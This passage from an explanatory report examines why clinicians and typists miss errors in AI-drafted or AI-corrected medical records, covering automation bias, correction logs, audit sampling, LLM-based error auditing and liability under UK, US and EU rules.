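| Real error, not flagged | The higher scorers missed about twice as many and lost their advantage |

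The checker helped students with the errors it flagged but made them do worse on the rest of the text. Greater verbal skill did not make them less likely to be misled by its false alarms. Without the checker, students who scored higher on verbal skill were good at finding the errors it missed. With it on, they did no better than the lower scorers, apparently because they looked less carefully at text without a coloured line under it.

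The San Mateo Daily Journal reported early results from 33 undergraduates that showed the same pattern. Higher scorers averaged five errors without the checker and 16 with it, while lower scorers averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. The full experiment had only 15 planted passages, so the early count must have included other mistakes or come from a different version of the letter.

Half of the checker's flags in the letter were false, a rate comparable to that of some current tools on real radiology reports. But the participants were students editing a business letter, with no patient at risk and no recording or image to consult. The experiment is good evidence that a checker can make people worse at finding the errors it misses, but it cannot show how large the effect would be among medical typists.

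### Automation bias

The students' behaviour is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes or to stop checking text it hasn't flagged. To measure this bias, researchers have to compare people who see the machine's output with people who don't. Galletta and colleagues made that comparison, but Biro and colleagues didn't, so automation bias is a likely but not the only possible explanation for the doctors' misses.

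Dratsch and colleagues studied automation bias in a different task, reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Sánchez (2026) reviews their experiment, among other studies, in *Augmentation or erosion?* and reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong and when the AI missed a cancer. These failures resemble accepting a bad correction and overlooking an error the AI didn't flag. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm preliminary because it comes from single studies or from designs with clear weaknesses, such as simulated reading sessions.

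Reviewers are often right to follow the machine. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A reviewer who accepts 95 percent of suggestions may be unbiased, since 95 percent may be right. Accepting wrong suggestions almost as readily as right ones is a sign of bias. Asking reviewers to choose an answer before they see the suggestion can help, but experiments have had mixed results.

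### Rare errors

People find it hard to keep looking for something that seldom appears. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts they read were sound. Yet four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) contained a serious error, far more than a hospital should accept from a tool in daily use. If rarity makes errors harder to catch, doctors using a better tool might miss an even larger share of its errors.

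AI drafts of hospital documents seem to be improving. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) reports that 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented information and 47 percent left out something clinically relevant. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot at one Californian hospital unit in which errors were rare. The two studies used different tools and kinds of document, so the figures do not measure progress directly.

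Better drafts can leave fewer errors in the record even if reviewers become careless. The number that remains is

errors left = errors in the drafts × share that reviewers miss

To tell whether a new model had made its records safer, a hospital would need to know both how many errors the model makes and what share of them reviewers miss. Suppose a hypothetical set of 100 drafts contains 40 errors and reviewers miss 20 percent of them, leaving eight. If a better model makes only four errors, at most four can remain. But if it makes 20 and reviewers miss half, ten remain, which is worse than before.

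No study described here varied only the frequency of errors and measured how many errors reviewers missed. Researchers could do this by giving two groups of doctors the same faulty drafts, mixed with a few correct drafts for one group and many for the other.

### Fluent wording

A clumsy sentence or a misspelling such as "hom" can alert a reader to a problem. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that LLM output is fluent even when it is wrong, so an invented finding reads as smoothly as a real one.

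Fluent writing can also hide poor reasoning. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations between patients and clinicians. In the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, the computer scientist Sarah Preum sums up the finding: "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The team found that AI-drafted replies do not consistently reduce clinicians' work and may add editing.

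This makes fluency a plausible cause of missed errors, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would put the same wrong fact into a polished draft and a clumsy one and count how many reviewers caught it in each. Fluency also cannot explain all the misses in Biro and colleagues' simulation, where at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed a visible flaw, a misspelled drug name.

### Familiarity with one's own text

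Writers who reread their own work may see what they meant to write. This could explain why one physician in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues signed a note with "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

A doctor reviewing an AI draft based on their own notes is partly reading familiar text. A doctor who wrote "D/C" may read the expansion with the intended meaning already in mind, and a colleague without that expectation might be more likely to question it. But the same familiarity helps with other errors. A colleague who had not seen the child could not check an invented chest X-ray against their own memory of the visit.

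Physicians may also adopt the AI's wording. Song and colleagues measured how closely each edited note matched the AI draft and the note the same physician had written without AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.83 for the draft and 0.69 for the physician's own note. Only one of the six physicians stayed closer to their own wording. Keeping the draft's wording explains much of the time saved, but it also means errors in the draft were likely to remain unless the physician noticed them.

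None of these studies gave the same faulty draft to both the doctor who had treated the patient and a colleague who had not. That comparison would show whether familiarity with the patient does more harm or good, and the result might differ between expansions and additions.

### Time pressure

The physicians in the South Korean study took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note and 32 seconds to edit an AI draft. The example notes in the paper have fewer than 80 words, so 32 seconds is long enough to read one carefully, but it leaves little time to open the patient's record and check each test, drug and appointment.

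Longer notes take longer to check. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. A clinic with 20 patients a day would need 90 minutes of editing. If managers expect the software to save that time, doctors will be under pressure to check less.

Biro and colleagues list burnout and workload among the possible reasons the doctors missed errors, but they did not vary how much time the doctors had. In the Stanford pilot, physicians benefited by reporting significantly less burnout, though the time they saved was modest compared with how much easier the work felt. The pilot's brief summary gives no reason to assume that the work felt easier because they were checking less, which would be a concern.

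Short review times alone don't show that a hospital's doctors are careless. An experienced doctor may check a simple note properly in 20 seconds, and a slow doctor may spend two minutes on style. Review times are more informative when compared with the errors that remained.

### No access to the source

A reviewer without the source cannot reliably find an error that only the source reveals. The typists who did well in the study by Zhou and colleagues had the recordings, so a doctor who checks an AI scribe's draft without the audio should not expect the same result.

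Reviewers can miss errors even with the source on the screen, though. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors saw the patients' messages beside the drafts, but 15 of the 20 sent a reply that ignored the signs of ketoacidosis in a parent's message. They may have read the message quickly and let the draft's mention of a stomach virus influence how they interpreted it. The vaccination error was different because doctors needed the current guidance, rather than the patient's message, to see that the advice was out of date.

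*For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to find. A doctor can read every word of a draft and not notice that it leaves out an allergy.

Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts. They looked for the missing items in the notes that the six physicians had written without AI, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item. Song and colleagues infer that the details were relatively unimportant. Alternatively, the physicians and the LLM may tend to overlook the same things, in which case a physician's review would rarely restore them.

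### How far training and experience help

There is some evidence that experience helps reviewers reject wrong text. In the South Korean study, only the least experienced physician kept the invented splint and dressing, but with one error and six physicians, this could easily be due to chance. In the emergency radiology study by Shen and colleagues, experienced radiologists found far more planted errors than residents did. They worked without an AI's suggestions, however, so the result doesn't show that experience stops people from trusting a machine too much.

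In Galletta and colleagues' experiment, students with higher verbal scores were better at finding errors when they worked without the checker. With it, they were no better than the other students at finding the errors it missed. If the same happens in hospitals, a department can't assume that its best proofreaders will still be its best when they use the software.

Training people in how AI works does not fully solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians who had received such training. The training did not prevent automation bias, but because the trial studied trained physicians, it does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

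Long use of AI might even weaken the skills that reviewers need. In another study that Sánchez reviews, doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after AI assistance became routine. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Looking for adenomas is also a very different task from reviewing text corrections.

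Specific training may work better than general warnings about AI. Biro and colleagues call for research into which errors LLMs are likely to make and when. The children's emergency department could already tell its doctors to compare every expanded abbreviation with the original note, which is clearer than "check the draft carefully". None of these studies tested whether such an instruction would help doctors catch more than six errors in 22.

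## Sign-off, audit and learning from past corrections

A signed report shows only its final wording. To find out what its reviewers miss, a hospital also needs a record of each correction the software suggested, what the reviewer did with it and what the source contained.

### The correction log

If a typist changes "intrarectal" to "intraductal", later readers can't tell that the report ever contained another word, or whether a person or the software chose the new one. A correction log keeps that information. An entry might look like this:

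| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | "An intrarectal mass was seen on the left side" | Restoring the earlier wording |
| List shown | "Intraductal", "intrarectal" | Seeing whether the right word was on offer |
| Scores | 0.630, 0.034 | Checking calibration |
| Choice | "Intraductal", picked from the list | Telling a picked word from a typed one or a silent correction |
| Person | Typist 14 | Asking what the typist heard |
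| Time | 10:42 on 3 March | Finding out who read the report before and after the change |
| Software version | Model 2.3, with the February dictionary | Finding other reports with the same fault |
| Source opened | No | Separating checked choices from guesses |

Suppose a pharmacist asks why a patient with itching is on hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. The log shows that the doctor's text had "hydroxyzine" and that a typist accepted the software's first suggestion. The hospital restores "hydroxyzine" as a dated amendment and keeps the wrong version in the history, because someone may have acted on it. It then contacts everyone who opened the report while it contained the error.

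The version number lets the hospital search for every other report in which the same model made the same change. Someone should check each change against its source, because undoing them all at once would bring back any real errors the software had fixed.

Hospitals may struggle to get the version number. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, could not get one for any of the three commercial AI scribes they tested. A hospital can ask for it in the contract. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the British medical device regulator, tells health service boards to secure rights to audit compliance and manage changes, including when a supplier updates its model.

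The original recording and transcript may also have been deleted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows a hospital to delete both once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless the hospital needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Without the recording, an auditor can see from the log what changed but often can't tell which wording was right. Keeping the recordings for a random sample of consultations would preserve some evidence without storing every conversation.

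### Why the share of text edited does not measure safety

The easiest figure to calculate is how much of the text people changed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. For 960 notes, the supplier divided the number of word edits by the number of words in the final note. The median was 9.0 percent, and physicians left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

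The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words and family doctors changed 8.3 percent, but both groups gave their drafts the same median quality score, the highest possible. Much of the specialists' editing was therefore probably about style or format, although their figures come from fewer than 30 notes.

An edit rate weights every word equally. One draft wrongly told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another included an irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer. Deleting either might change 1 or 2 percent of a note, but only the first deletion protects the patient. Nineteen of the 356 drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error that the physicians thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

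A high edit rate doesn't prove that doctors checked carefully either. In the paediatric trial, doctors edited most of the drafts but left nearly half of the errors in place.

Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, as an early sign of less careful checking. Better drafts would also raise that share, so a rise is a reason to audit the notes but doesn't prove that physicians are checking less.

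### Comparing the draft, the final note and the source

The most informative check is to compare both the draft and the final note with the recording or image. This gives separate counts of the errors the reviewer fixed, left in and added. Someone other than the reviewer should do the checking. The physicians in the Davis pilot, for example, rated drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and would probably miss any errors they had already missed in the note.

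### Auditing a random sample

Comparing every note takes too long, so a hospital has to sample, and the sample must include reports that the software did not flag. In this invented month, auditors check 400 of 10,000 signed reports against the source, and each faulty report has one error:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reports signed | 500 | 9,500 |
| Reports checked | 100 | 300 |
| Reports still containing an error | 6 | 6 |
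| Estimated errors left | 6/100 × 500 = 30 | 6/300 × 9,500 = 190 |

About 220 errors remain. An audit of the flagged reports alone would have led the hospital to expect 30.

The estimate of 190 is rough because it is based on only six errors in 300 reports, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 90 to 410. Even if the auditors had found no errors, the true number could still be as high as about 95, because that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 1 percent.

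Auditors miss errors too. If two of them check the same reports independently, their overlap gives an estimate of the total:

total errors ≈ found by the first × found by the second / found by both

The two annotators in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues found 329 errors between them, including 171 that both found. If each found about 250, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 365, so both missed about 36. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, and some are much harder to find than others.

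### Planting known errors

A hospital can also test its reviewers with planted errors. It copies reports into a test system, plants errors in a few, and has reviewers work through them as usual. The planted errors must never enter live records. Some of them should be errors that the software doesn't flag. If reviewers correct 18 of 20 flagged errors but only 6 of 20 unflagged ones, they are relying on the flags.

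The same approach works for testing an AI scribe. In a separate study from the one on patients' messages, Biro and colleagues (2025) had trainee doctors read scripted consultations to two AI scribes. The scripts showed exactly what each note should contain. The 44 drafts had 127 errors, an average of 2.9 each.

Scripts can be easier for AI scribes than real speech. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios containing details that scribes tend to mishandle, and 18 percent of the resulting notes had a confirmed error, compared with 43 percent for recorded consultations between real clinicians and actors. A test also needs enough cases. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests based on two simulated consultations, which can reveal that a scribe invents things but not how often.

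### How the auditor's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. An LLM searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two LLMs from different developers then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third LLM settled disagreements. This review confirmed 618 findings, including some duplicates, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3 percent).

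The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

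The scribes also invented patients' names and sexes. They had no access to a patient record, which might have supplied these details in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8 percent. All these figures describe drafts, and Fox and colleagues did not test how many of the errors clinicians would catch before signing, or how many errors clinicians make when they write the notes themselves.

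They then took 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, and had the stricter of the two LLMs review them under two different instructions:

| Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the error if you can defend doing so | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| Keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The notes, transcripts and model were the same both times. The choice of model also mattered. Under the strict instruction, the other developer's model found errors in 54.8 percent of the notes.

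Neither instruction gives the true rate. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to check samples of the confirmed findings. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had also mixed in rejected findings, nine for the physician and four for the outside clinician, and both accepted all of them. The strict instruction may have excluded real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone asks them to check. The researchers point out that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

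A hospital that counts errors should define what counts as one, with examples, and publish the definition beside the error rate. If the rate falls from 30 to 20 percent in the year the hospital hires new auditors, the notes may have improved or the new auditors may be more lenient. Having the new auditors recheck some of last year's notes would show which. A hospital also can't compare suppliers' figures unless the suppliers counted errors in the same way.

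How common omissions appear also depends on the unit counted. Omissions made up 54 and 83 percent of the errors in Biro's two scribes, but only 23 percent of the findings in the census. In the census, 15.4 percent of notes had an omission, close to the 18 percent that Taylor and colleagues found.

Sample size also limits what an audit can show. With 115 notes, the 95 percent confidence interval was 20.5 to 36.6 percent, which Fox and colleagues consider too wide to distinguish two products that differ by ten percentage points.

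### Training the tool on accepted corrections

Developers can also use a correction log to improve the software. They can add the corrected sentences to a language model's training text, or use the pairs of original and chosen words to estimate which slips people make most often. Repeated rejections can show which abbreviations are missing from the department's list.

The log records the changes reviewers accepted, some of which may be wrong. Suppose the software proposes changing "intestine" to "mass" 50 times in a year, and 30 of these changes are right. The typists accept all 50 without replaying the dictation. A developer who treats acceptance as proof that a change is right will train the next model on 20 wrong examples. If the developer also calibrates the confidence scores against the log, this suggestion will show a confidence near 100 percent, although it is right only 60 percent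 of the time.

At that score, the software might start making the change without showing it to anyone, so nobody could reject it. If the log counts these silent corrections as accepted, the next version will learn the software's own mistakes as if they were correct.

The simplest safeguard is to train only on corrections that someone has checked against the recording, so the log should show whether the typist played it. The developer should exclude silent corrections from the training data unless an auditor has confirmed them. The log has no entry for errors that the software never flagged, so the developer should add those found in random audits. Otherwise the new model will miss the same kinds of errors.

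Before release, the hospital should test each new version on a fixed set of reports that have known answers and that the developer has never used for training. It should keep the old version so that it can switch back. When someone traces a wrong correction, the developer should remove it from both the training data and the patient's record.

Hospitals also need permission to use the data this way. NHS England's guidance on using scribes for patients' care does not cover training AI products, which has different requirements. It tells organisations to make sure suppliers do not use patient data for anything beyond the individual's care.

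### Who answers for a signed record

NHS England says the person who uses an AI scribe is "responsible and accountable for the accuracy" of what enters the record. That person must check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. The clinician who signs the notes is therefore professionally accountable for errors the software made.

It is less clear who pays compensation. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes liability as "largely uncharted", with little case law. It warns that a claim may fall on the hospital trust, which has a duty to the patient that it cannot delegate. The trust can reduce its exposure through its contract with the supplier.

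Under the same guidance, hospitals should ask suppliers for their rates of errors and omissions, audit clinical documents continuously, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The guidance covers tools that turn speech into notes, which includes a correction feature inside an AI scribe but not a spelling checker for typed reports. The NHS's clinical safety standards for digital products apply more widely and would probably cover both.

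### Medical device rules in Britain and the United States

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which software counts as a medical device. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, does not count scribes as devices if they only produce transcripts, summaries or draft letters for a clinician to review. It also excludes a tool that points out potentially missing data for the clinician to accept or reject. The guidance does not name correction tools, but one that proposes wording for review closely resembles these examples. A tool that suggests diagnoses would be a device, and so would a plain scribe if its maker advertises that it guides treatment. None of the examples covers software that only corrects spelling silently.

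In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current position in January 2026 in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that supports medical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA staff explained in a March presentation, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026):

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
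- It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions without directing them.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

These conditions determine which software can avoid device regulation, and do not require anyone to review every correction. The FDA takes automation bias into account under the last condition, and considers it a greater risk when a decision is urgent.

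A tool that only changes "lugns" to "lungs" gives no medical recommendation, so it probably doesn't need this exemption. The FDA's separate exclusions for administrative software and electronic patient records may fit it better. An LLM that flags a radiologist's recommended follow-up as possibly wrong is closer to decision support and would need to meet the four conditions. A checker that analyses the X-ray itself does not meet the first condition.

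### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Showing doctors a suggestion without giving them a practical way to check it would fit poorly with these aims.

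Article 14 probably does not cover most correction tools, because fixing spelling is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would normally cover a tool that is a medical device and needs an outside body's assessment under EU law, for example because it interprets images to support a diagnosis.

The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A hospital buying such a tool should confirm the dates in the current legal text.

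### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes notice what the signing clinician missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), from the statutory patient watchdog Healthwatch England, presents a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 personal accounts. In the poll, 69 percent said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

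In several of the accounts, a patient caught an error that a professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another case from the watchdog's warning. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage.

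The 44 people chose to come forward, so their accounts can't show how common such errors are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. It wants national standards on how staff must check summaries, and clarity about who is liable for mistakes.

### Should the duty fall on the person who signs?

The case for holding the signing clinician responsible for the note is that they were in the room, know the patient and can refuse to sign. The patient also has one named person to ask. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, takes this position. Its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, says in Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent* that doctors are responsible for the notes that transcription software produces.

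The Royal College of Physicians objects that the MHRA's decision will place more responsibility on individual clinicians and trusts, whereas device regulation would have shared it more widely. It argues that a scribe's selection of what to include in a summary involves judgement about what matters. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the ruling relies on doctors to judge products they are not trained to assess.

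Requiring clinicians to review AI output does not ensure that they catch its errors. Fortune (2025) reported that a false AI-written diagnosis entered an NHS patient's record even though the rules for that kind of tool required a clinician to check its output first.

The objectors have the stronger case where the signer cannot check the text. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a recording that was easy to open. But the doctor did not choose the software, set its thresholds or decide how much time to allow for each note, and cannot tell from one note that an update has made the tool drop words like "not" more often. The hospital and the supplier control those things, so they should be responsible for them.
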